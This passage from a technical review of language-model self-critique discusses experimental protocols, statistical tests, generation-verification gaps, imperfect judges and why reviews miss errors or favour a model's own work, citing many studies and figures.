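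Models may also have seen the test questions during training. If a model gives a memorised answer on its first attempt, the review has nothing to correct, which hides any benefit. If the memorised answer appears only on the second pass, the review looks more effective than it is. Bilal and colleagues tested five models on LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit this exposure, and voting beat revision for all five, by up to 20.4 points. The two methods were much closer on older mathematics benchmarks. Memorisation might explain the difference, but so might the change of subject, since the LiveBench questions were logic and spatial puzzles. For tasks like scheduling and satisfiability, researchers can avoid the problem by using a program to generate new questions.

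### A protocol with six arms

Kamoi and colleagues distinguish three questions that earlier papers often treated as one: whether a model can improve its best first answer on its own, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than what other methods would produce.

In 2026, Stav and colleagues found gains on satisfiability problems with no answer key in the review, which helps answer the first question for that task. They did not compare review with voting, so the third question remains open.

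An experiment that covers all three questions could run as follows:

1. Write a first prompt that states every requirement the review prompt will mention. Put equal effort into both prompts, and tune them on questions outside the test set.
2. Generate one answer to each test question and save it, along with its token count and whether the model finished. All six arms start from these saved answers.
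3. Run the arms in the table with the same temperature and a token limit that lets nearly every attempt finish.
4. Mark every final answer with the same program, then read a sample of the changed answers by hand to catch formatting errors.
5. Record how often each review ran and how often it changed the answer.

| Arm | After the first answer | Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
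| Keep | Nothing | None | Starting point |
| Vote | The model answers again from scratch, and the most common answer wins | Keep | Extra computation without critique |
| Self-critique | The model reviews and revises its answer | Keep | Total effect of the second pass |
| Self-critique | As above | Vote | Value of critique over further attempts at equal cost |
| Other reviewer | A different model writes the critique, and the original model revises | Self-critique | Change of reviewer |
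| Located error | The model learns where the error is, then revises | Self-critique, on wrong answers only | Difficulty of finding the error |
| External check | The model sees test results or a source, then revises | Self-critique | Outside information |

The saved answer counts as the first vote. If the critique and revision together use as many tokens as two answers, the model generates two more answers, for a total of three votes. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it does not work for essays. For essays, a judge could instead choose among several drafts that together use as many tokens as the saved answer, critique and revision.

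The other reviewer should not state the answer in its critique, or the original model may just copy it. The reviewer's own accuracy on the test questions is also worth measuring, because if its answers are more accurate than the original model's revised answers, a user could ask the reviewer instead.

Only wrong answers can be used in the arm that tells the model where its error is, so this arm measures a recovery rate, not overall accuracy. Researchers can locate the errors by marking drafts by hand, or plant the errors themselves. Pointing to an error also reveals that there is one, so a variant in which the model is told only "this answer contains an error" is needed to separate the two effects. Suppose the model repairs 15% of its wrong answers unaided, 20% when it knows there is an error and 60% when it knows where the error is. Its main weakness would then be locating errors, since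 it can fix most of them once it knows where they are.

The external check must not reveal the final score, because that would reintroduce information from the answer key. For programming tasks, the model can see the results of one set of tests during the review while a hidden set is used for scoring.

Recording how often self-critique leads the model to try again helps detect a method that does nothing. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, in which a model judges its answer and tries again only if it finds the answer wrong. The smallest model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never tried again. Reflexion still appeared to be among the best methods on GSM8K, scoring 74.0% against 70.1% for a baseline using equal compute, because it was only producing a single answer, which takes little compute.

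### Testing paired results

Because all the arms use the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. McNemar's test does this for two arms by ignoring every question where both are right or both are wrong. For self-critique against the saved answers, that leaves the repairs and the harms. If the review had no net effect, a changed mark would be as likely to be a repair as a harm, like the two sides of a coin. The test statistic measures how far the counts are from an even split:

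(repairs − harms)² / (repairs + harms)

Suppose a review of 400 answers makes 32 repairs and 16 harms. The statistic is 16²/48, or 5.33, and the p-value is about 0.02. An imbalance at least this large would therefore occur about 2% of the time if repairs and harms were equally likely. With 8 repairs and 4 harms on 100 questions, accuracy rises by the same 4 points, but the statistic is only 1.33 and the p-value about 0.25. (For counts this small an exact calculation is better, and it gives 0.39.)

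A confidence interval shows more directly which effects each experiment can rule out. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.6 to 7.4 points with 400 questions and −2.7 to 10.7 points with 100. The smaller experiment's result is compatible with a useful gain, no effect or a modest loss, so a researcher should not report it as evidence that review makes no difference.

The test requires separate counts of repairs (wrong answers made right) and harms (right answers made wrong). Huang and colleagues' totals for GPT-4 on GSM8K are consistent with anything from 8 harms and no repairs to 17 harms and 9 repairs, so the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.12.

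The same method works for comparing self-critique with voting, using the questions that only one of them gets right. With six arms and several tasks, some differences will look significant by chance. Mirzaei applied a Holm correction, which sets stricter thresholds when there are more comparisons. Ten results were significant when he corrected within each combination of model and benchmark, but only two were when he corrected across all 36 comparisons. With 150 questions per benchmark, he could typically detect only differences of at least about five or six points.

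These calculations account for variation from the choice of questions but not for randomness in the model's outputs. If the temperature is above zero, researchers should repeat the whole experiment several times and report how much the results vary.

### From results to a map

A researcher can arrange the results as a map, with tasks as rows, models as columns and a separate sheet for each protocol. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, that Stav and colleagues measured. An asterisk marks a difference that is significant under McNemar's test. BIG-Bench Extra Hard appears in two parts, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions.

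| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | +30.3* | +18.0* | +14.1* | +22.2* | +3.0* |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | +8.6* | +3.2* | +11.7* | +5.2* | +1.4* |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | −1.3 | −0.5 | +3.8* | +5.8* | +1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | +3.0 | +2.5 | +6.5* | +7.0* | +1.2 |

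The satisfiability row is positive throughout, while the multiple-choice results depend on the model. The satisfiability problems had no separate critique step and the other tasks did, so a difference between these rows may come from the protocol. In the last column, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the other three rows, so a difference between that exam and the other tasks may come from the model.

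A cell is more useful with an interval and a verdict. Zhang's counts for Phi-4-reasoning-plus show a gain of 7.3 points on Corr2Cause (interval about 5.9 to 8.7), so that cell is marked "helps". The change on GSM8K is −0.3 points (interval −1.4 to 0.8), so that cell is marked "undecided". The reliability boundary lies between the "helps" and "harms" cells, and the undecided cells show where its position is uncertain. Each cell should also include the harm and recovery rates and the difference from voting.

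Researchers can check how well the map extends to untested tasks by leaving out one tested task, predicting its result from the others, comparing the prediction with the measurement, and repeating this for every task. If the predictions are usually close, it is reasonable to extend the map to a new task with the same model, protocol, answer format and way of checking. It is better to carry over the harm and recovery rates than the gain, because the gain also depends on the model's initial accuracy on the new task.

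The effect of self-critique on one task may not carry over to another, even within the same benchmark. With self-critique, Mistral Large gained 8.6 points on the open-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard and lost 1.3 on the multiple-choice part. When a new task differs in some important way from those already tested, a pilot on a few hundred marked questions is safer than a prediction.

The effect of self-critique should be measured again for each new model, even if the tasks and prompts stay the same. With identical Reflexion code, Mirzaei's 1.5-billion-parameter model never retried a question, while the 3-billion-parameter model retried 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the competition problems. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its score fell, but the other four models' scores did not. Stav and colleagues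 warn that such patterns may not hold for future models.

Retesting every cell in the map for each new release would be expensive, so researchers could start with the cells closest to the boundary, where a small rise in initial accuracy is enough to turn a gain from self-critique into a loss.

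## Measuring whether a model judges answers better than it produces them

Self-critique requires a model to judge an answer and write a better one. Researchers can test judgment separately by having the model choose among several of its own answers. If the answers it chooses are better than its average answer, the model has a generation-verification gap.

### Selection and yes/no accuracy

Let Q(x, y) be the quality of answer y to question x, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a mathematics problem, Q is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model draws N answers independently and selects one of them, y*. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap as the expected quality of the selected answer minus the expected quality of a single draw:

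gap(N) = E[Q(x, y*)] − E[Q(x, y)]

If a model is right 40% of the time on one draw and 52% of the time when it selects from four, gap(4) is 12 percentage points. Selecting at random gives a gap of zero, and a model that selects worse than chance has a negative gap.

The gap also depends on how much the draws vary. If the model has a 40% chance of being right on every question, at least one of four independent draws is right 87% of the time. A perfect judge would pick a right answer whenever there was one, so the gap can be at most 47 points. If the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the gap is zero no matter how well it judges.

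A more common measure is yes/no verification accuracy, the share of single answers that the model correctly labels as right or wrong, but it can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer is 90% accurate but useless for selection. Another judge that approves 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones is only 81% accurate, but 98.6% of the answers it approves are right. Selecting from those answers therefore improves on the model's original 90% by 8.6 points.

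A judge can also grade answers badly but still choose well between them. If it gives every right answer 4 out of 10 and every wrong answer 3, a pass mark of 5 will fail them all, yet choosing the highest-scoring answer will select a right one whenever there is one. Accuracy pooled over many questions can also reflect a judge's ability to spot easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found some of this in a model that scored software patches. The model separated good patches from bad ones slightly less well within a task (0.75, where 0.5 is chance) than across all tasks (0.79).

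*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "verifier gain", the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, it is 0 for the first judge and 8.6 points for the second. The researchers compared verifier gain with the actual improvement for 144 pairs of models, in which one model kept answering until the other approved. Verifier gain predicted the improvement better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three, as expected for a measure that assumes unlimited attempts.

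### Gaps across tasks and models

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap in several families of openly available models. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. The gap is the accuracy of the answers that passed the model's own filter minus the accuracy of all its answers. The accuracy of the answers that passed is what you would expect from picking one of them at random.

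The table shows their results for the Qwen-2 family, with model sizes in billions of parameters and gaps in percentage points. The Sudoku puzzles used a 4 × 4 grid.

| Model size | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.2% | +0.2 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 48.8% | +1.3 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
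| 7 | 76.4% | +2.4 | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 | 81.7% | +2.5 | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

On arithmetic problems, the gap was small but grew with model size. On trivia, it stayed below one point even for the largest model. On Sudoku, selection almost tripled the largest model's accuracy but did not improve the others'. A Sudoku grid is easy to check in principle, but a model must still check the rows, columns and blocks without a mistake, and Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not reason well enough to do so.

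The absolute gap understates what a strong model achieves, because a model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gap on each question by the room left for improvement, then average over questions. On GSM8K, this relative gap rose from 0.4% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 20.2% for the largest. With some judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend.

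The judging method can determine whether the gap is positive or negative. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 with 14 billion parameters gained 1.8 points when it reasoned in writing before each yes/no verdict. It lost 5.6 points when it rated how likely each answer was to be correct, without written reasoning, and the researchers kept the top-rated fifth. A negative gap therefore doesn't prove that a model can't judge its own answers, since another judging method might work.

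These results are for base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions or reason. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that newer reasoning models gained very little from judging their own answers. A likely reason is that they already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained more from judging answers by other model families, so a small gain on their own answers doesn't mean they are poor judges in general.

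### Search, recall and taste

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three reasons why judging might be easier than producing.

Checking an answer can be much quicker than searching for it, as with Boolean satisfiability and Sudoku. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on these two tasks and on mathematics than on questions about general or specialist knowledge. Checking has less of an advantage in matrix multiplication, because the obvious way to check the product is to multiply again.

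Recognition can also be easier than recall. A model that answers "What is the capital of France?" wrongly may still answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly. In training experiments, Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to verify facts before they could produce them.

This result need not conflict with the near-zero trivia gap that Song and colleagues measured, because the two studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues showed models right answers and invented wrong ones. In the selection test, the model must produce the right answer at least once, and the wrong answers are ones plausible enough for it to have generated. A model may easily reject "Banana" as the capital of France but struggle to reject a city it has just named.

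The third reason is that people can recognise quality they cannot create. Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction by having Qwen3 models compare their own stories in pairs and select the one that won most often. The selected stories beat a single sampled story more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories compared and was greater for the larger model. GPT-5.2 judged which stories were better, so the result may partly reflect tastes it shares with the Qwen3 models, such as a preference for a certain style.

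A model can also become a good judge without becoming able to produce answers at all. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved this for judges that score an answer by how much more probable training has made it:

score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Suppose the judge has to score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one. The theorem shows that a model can learn to do this even if training multiplies its total probability of writing a right answer by no more than e^(δ/β). With δ = β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a right answer can become a perfect judge while that chance stays below three in a billion.

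The theorem shows that such a judge can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Given a valid and an invalid route in networks it had not seen, the model scored the valid one higher 99.3% of the time. It never produced a valid route itself. Its gap under the selection definition is therefore zero, despite its almost perfect judgement, because it has no valid routes of its own to select.

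### The ceiling set by an imperfect judge

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on every question, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The model keeps answering until the judge accepts. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 36 of the 54 accepted answers are right, or 66.7%. The chances are the same on every attempt, so the accepted answer is right 66.7% of the time however many attempts it took.

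If the model has to stop after N draws, it may end up with no accepted answer. Iyengar gives the chance that it submits a right one. Let a be the share of draws that are both right and accepted (0.36 here) and s the share that are accepted (0.54). Then:

success after N draws = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

This gives 36.0% for one draw, 52.6% for two, 65.3% for five and 66.6% for ten. A perfect judge would reach 99.4% with ten draws.

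The most effective way to raise the ceiling in this example is to reduce false acceptances, because accepting a wrong answer ends the search, while rejecting a right one only requires another draw. If the judge accepted 10% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the ceiling would rise to 85.7%. If it accepted every right answer but still accepted 30% of wrong ones, the ceiling would rise only to 69.0%.

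*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that imperfect tests limit how much repeated attempts can help in programming. Models wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and the researchers then checked the accepted programs with a much larger hidden set. Even with unlimited attempts, many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

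Iyengar's results for similar tests seem to point the other way because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them, so its accepted programs can still be more trustworthy.

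Extra attempts can be harmful because, in practice, some questions are harder than others. Stroebl and colleagues give an example with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. An accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. Most easy tasks end at the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, these figures imply that the model should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free.

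Asking more judges may not help either, since they can make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight language models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine randomly chosen ones raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed final accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

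### General-purpose verifiers

A system can also score every answer and pick the one with the highest score. Its maximum accuracy then depends on how often the top-scoring answers are right, which may be more or less often than all accepted answers. On MATH-500, answers picked by a score that combined several judges were right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the yes/no judges. On GPQA, the same scoring method reached about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single yes/no verdict.

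*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to get finer scores from an ordinary language model without training it. A model that rates two solutions from 1 to 5 often gives both the same number. The method instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so two solutions that would both receive a 5 can still get different scores. It uses a 20-point scale, repeats the rating, and averages over separate criteria, such as whether the solution meets the specification and whether the logs show errors.

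In one case, two attempts to speed up a database query both ran faster, but only one checked its output against the original. A conventional 5-point judge gave them the same score in 88 of 100 trials and scored the correct attempt higher in 12. The averaged 20-point score was higher for the correct attempt in 77 trials and for the faulty one in 23. The averaged score therefore used weak evidence that rounding had hidden, but it also sometimes favored the faulty attempt where the 5-point judge had tied them.

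On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time on one attempt. When the verifier chose among five attempts, the success rate rose to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier captured about 38% of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, selection raised the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement. Those candidates came from three models, the best of which scored 76.8% alone, so selection gained 1.4 points over using that model.

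Gemini 2.5 Flash was the verifier in both tests and had not written any of the solutions. The results show that a model can usefully select among another model's answers, even when the other model is newer, but they don't measure how well GPT-5.5 would select among its own.

### When judging is harder than producing

Rejecting a wrong answer can be harder than finding a right one, particularly if the judge has to prove that the answer is wrong. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each program, a model had to write a valid input that made the program give the wrong output. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, although its competition rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself.

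o3-mini's success rate at breaking faulty programs rose only to 9.3% when it was given a correct program for comparison, so not knowing the right answer was apparently not the main obstacle. To break a program, a model has to work out where the logic fails and then construct a case that triggers the failure. A model solving the problem from scratch can use a familiar method without ever considering that mistake.

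The comparison probably exaggerates the difference for ordinary errors. The researchers removed programs that random inputs could break and favoured ones that had passed many tests, so the remaining faults were unusually subtle. The 48% is also estimated from the model's rating, not measured on these problems. A model that cannot construct a failing input might still judge a program likely to be wrong, which could be enough to choose a better one.

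These scores show that the gap can reverse, but they date from February 2025 and may not hold for current models. Training can improve this ability. In *Learning to Disprove* (2026), a model trained to write formal counterexamples, which a computer can check, solved more problems than general-purpose models on three sets of tasks.

### Choosing a draft and repairing one

A model can be good at choosing between drafts and still fail to improve them by revising. Revising requires it to find the fault, fix it and leave the rest intact, while choosing only requires it to rank complete answers, for which a rough estimate of their quality may be enough.

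The judge in the earlier example shows how far the two can diverge. Let t be the share of right answers it accepts (90%) and f the share of wrong answers it accepts (30%). Suppose the model revises an answer only when the judge rejects it. Let c be the chance that revising a rejected wrong answer makes it right, and d the chance that revising a rejected right answer makes it wrong. The recovery and harm rates are then:

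R = (1 − f) × c

H = (1 − t) × d

If revising is no better or worse than answering afresh, c is 40% and d is 60%, and one round of review raises accuracy from 40% to 54.4%. If the model mostly rewords its mistakes, c might be only 5%. With d at 50%, the recovery rate is then 3.5%, the harm rate is 5%, and accuracy rises by only 0.1 points. The judge is the same in both cases, and so is the 26.7-point gain from drawing new answers until it accepts one. The generation-verification gap depends on t and f, but not on c or d.

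*Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports below-chance recovery rates, so a low value of c is realistic. A model revising a faulty draft may repeat the draft's reasoning, while a new sample starts without that draft.

Revision can also succeed even when every candidate answer is wrong. If a model always schedules Ben and Chloe at the same time, it has no better schedule to select, but it can still notice the overlap and move Ben. Similarly, five drafts of a long report may each contain a different mistake. Even a perfect judge can then only select a flawed draft, while a reviser who finds the mistake in any one draft can correct it.

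## Why reviews miss errors, raise false alarms and favour the model's own work

To revise a draft, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, repair it and decide whether to keep the repair. The review's recovery and harm rates depend on how well the model does each step.

### From step rates to recovery and harm

Suppose a model flags 60% of its wrong answers and corrects half of those. Its recovery rate is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If it also flags 10% of its right answers and changes 80% of those to wrong ones, its harm rate is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. The break-even accuracy is then 30/38, or about 79%.

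In this example the model keeps every revision. If it instead compared each revision with the original, and kept 90% of the repairs but only half of the spoiled answers, recovery would fall to 27% and harm to 4%. Break-even accuracy would rise to 87%, so the benefit of a cautious final step can outweigh the repairs it loses.

The repair rate of one half also depends on how often the model locates the faults it notices. It might locate 60% of them and repair 75% of those, and repair 12.5% of the others it noticed by luck or by starting again. If it located every fault it noticed, its recovery rate would rise from 30% to 45%.

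Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured rates close to these in ten agents that carry out tasks on a command line. They identified the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, replayed the run up to that point, and scored the solution with the benchmark's tests. The agents could run their programs and read the output, so this was not intrinsic self-critique, but their checks still exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions. The agents repaired 49% of those. The checks passed 90% of the right solutions.

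The steps do not always happen in order. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested them with separate prompts on some of the harder GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 10% of its wrong solutions as incorrect but fixed 29% when asked to verify and correct them, probably by solving some problems again without identifying a fault. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as incorrect and fixed 27%. The study collected these labels only for wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect".

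### Locating an error and repairing it

Early evidence suggested that finding errors was the main difficulty. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, people without special training marked the first mistake, if any, in each solution and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in only 53% of cases.

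The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of its mistake. The model rewrote that step until it produced something different, then continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers picked the step at random. Giving the location helped a lot, but more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong.

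Locating the first error is harder than judging individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash Preview correctly labelled 81.6% of steps but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, so it is difficult to tell which error came first. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find mistakes in mathematics even when given the solution.

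Naming the type of error may also help a model more than marking where it occurs. *MMErroR* (2026) gave models faulty reasoning about images and asked for the right answer. Seeing the faulty reasoning barely helped, marking the wrong step helped modestly, and naming the type of error helped most, especially for the strongest models.

Those hints were accurate, but a model reviewing alone has to generate its own. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, giving models their own hints about an error's location lowered the share of errors fixed from 27% to 16% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek went from fixing 5 of 30 errors to fixing 8, but these numbers are too small to mean much. A wrong hint can lead the model to work on a step that was already correct.

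Reasoning models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's working and let it continue. On GSM8K, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong result in their working but gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%.

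The silent corrections also appeared when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues then calculated the average difference in the models' internal activity between runs with and without a silent correction. Adding this difference to a model's activity made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse. A transcript that never mentions a mistake is therefore weak evidence that the model missed it.

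### False alarms

A check that rarely flags right answers can still raise mostly false alarms if most answers are right. In Luo and colleagues' study, 93% of the agents' alarms were justified, but the reported rates imply that about two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong. With the same rates of flagging right and wrong answers, a check of 100 answers, 90 of them right, would flag about 6 wrong answers and 9 right ones.

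More thorough checking can add false alarms. When Tyen and colleagues asked models for a separate verdict on every step, with written reasoning, the models more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none. If each verdict has an independent 2% chance of being a false alarm, a 20-step solution without mistakes has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once.

A different model can find more errors than the original, but a larger share of its reports can be false alarms. In the code reviews that *When Does a Second Model Help?* analysed, a reviewer from another model family found 40% of the errors, and the original model in a fresh session found 37%. But only 36% of the other model's reports were correct, compared with 47% of the original model's.

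An alarm can also be accurate but irrelevant to whether the answer is right. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers that score badly on a set of checks. One check, for unsupported claims, flagged 30% of answers. Of those, 71.9% were right, compared with 72.9% of all answers. A typical unsupported claim was "Super Strength appears frequently in the dataset", which the model had based on a single count. This was a real fault, but it revealed little about whether the answer was right. A reviewer that rewrites the whole answer whenever it finds any fault puts many right answers at risk.

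### Planted errors and natural ones

Natural errors take a lot of work to study because someone has to find them first, so researchers often plant errors at known locations in correct work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered ones. An altered copy usually contained one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one citation error. Across the three copies, each type appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. The clean copies provided a measure of false alarms, although some of those alarms may have been correct because published papers can contain real errors. The planted errors also may not match natural ones, a limitation stated in the paper.

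A system can catch far more planted errors than errors it made itself. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in right answers from their database system, 60 of each kind. Fixed rules caught every error in the four kinds they covered, such as references to tables that did not exist. For the four kinds that required a language model's judgement, such as answering only part of the question, the system withheld 70–90% of the altered answers. But it barely distinguished the wrong answers it had actually produced from the right ones, withholding 43.7% of the wrong answers and 35.7% of the right ones.

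Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems. Researchers can plant an error in any problem, including the many that the model can solve, while natural errors are concentrated in the problems it finds difficult. Phan and colleagues also ran their models without planted errors, and the models reached a right answer after faulty working in less than 2% of all problems. That total includes the many problems with no faulty working to recover from. The three R1 models produced faulty working on between 5.5% and 17.5% of GSM8K problems and recovered in 7–11% of those cases, still far below their 55–78% rate of silent recovery from planted errors.

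Natural errors are also harder to recognise than planted ones even when the two look alike. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on multiplication and Sudoku solutions in which a planted error was followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They designed the planted errors to resemble natural ones. For multiplication, random draws from their error generator exactly reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors they sampled.

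The trained models still recognised a far smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors made by a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40%. When it announced a mistake without correcting it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

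A likely explanation is that a model makes a natural error when the wrong step is the most probable continuation of the text so far. When the model tries again from the same text, that step is still the most probable. A planted error is often a step the model would have been unlikely to write there, which makes it stand out. Planted errors are useful for comparing reviewers, but the detection rate on them is better read as an upper estimate of the share of natural errors a review will catch.

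### Continuing from an error and reading one

In two studies from 2025, researchers planted errors in a model's own finished or unfinished answer and reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered the text, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the original model continued from the altered version as if it had written it.

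With planted errors, Llama 3.3 70B still reached the right answer on GSM8K 43% of the time, compared with 96% without them. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 96% to 89%, while the smallest model, Command R7B, fell from 88% to 11%. Silver and colleagues concluded that models, including some without reasoning training, can correct themselves more often than earlier work suggested, but noted that the planted errors may have been artificially easy to catch.

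Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared two placements of the same error. In one, the error was in the user's message, and the model wrote a reply. In the other, it was in the model's own answer, and the model could continue writing. For instance, the text "The answer is 3", in response to 1 + 1, might appear in either place. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as:

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

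A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it is the model's has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, which means they were more accurate when the error was their own.

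The two studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. In both, Llama 3.3 70B failed to recover in most GSM8K cases, and reasoning models did well. Silver and colleagues compared their results with the view that models can hardly correct themselves at all, so a 43% success rate looked high. Tsui compared each model with its own performance when the same error appeared in a user's message, so a similar rate looked low. Tsui's comparison also shows that many of the failures were not due to missing knowledge.

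However, the blind spot does not show that models favour their own work. When an answer already ends with "The answer is 3", the model will most likely stop. When the same sentence appears in a user's message, the model has to write a reply, which gives it another chance to solve the problem. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which means much of the difficulty was in starting a correction. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of the answer's position in the conversation.

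A requested review also makes the model start writing again, so we shouldn't expect it to miss 64.5% of errors. Tsui's results for natural errors are more relevant. The models had already left these errors uncorrected, and they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them when Tsui put them in a user's message. That is a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. Changing the apparent author did not help with the remaining 90% or so.

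### Leniency towards the model's own answers

A review can also fail because the model notices a weakness but rates it too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had ten leading models rate actions and outputs, including code, for correctness or risk. Models often gave the same output a better rating when it appeared in their own earlier turn. The effect was strongest for outputs the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for text by people or other models. Tests that use prepared text by other writers will therefore tend to underestimate this bias.

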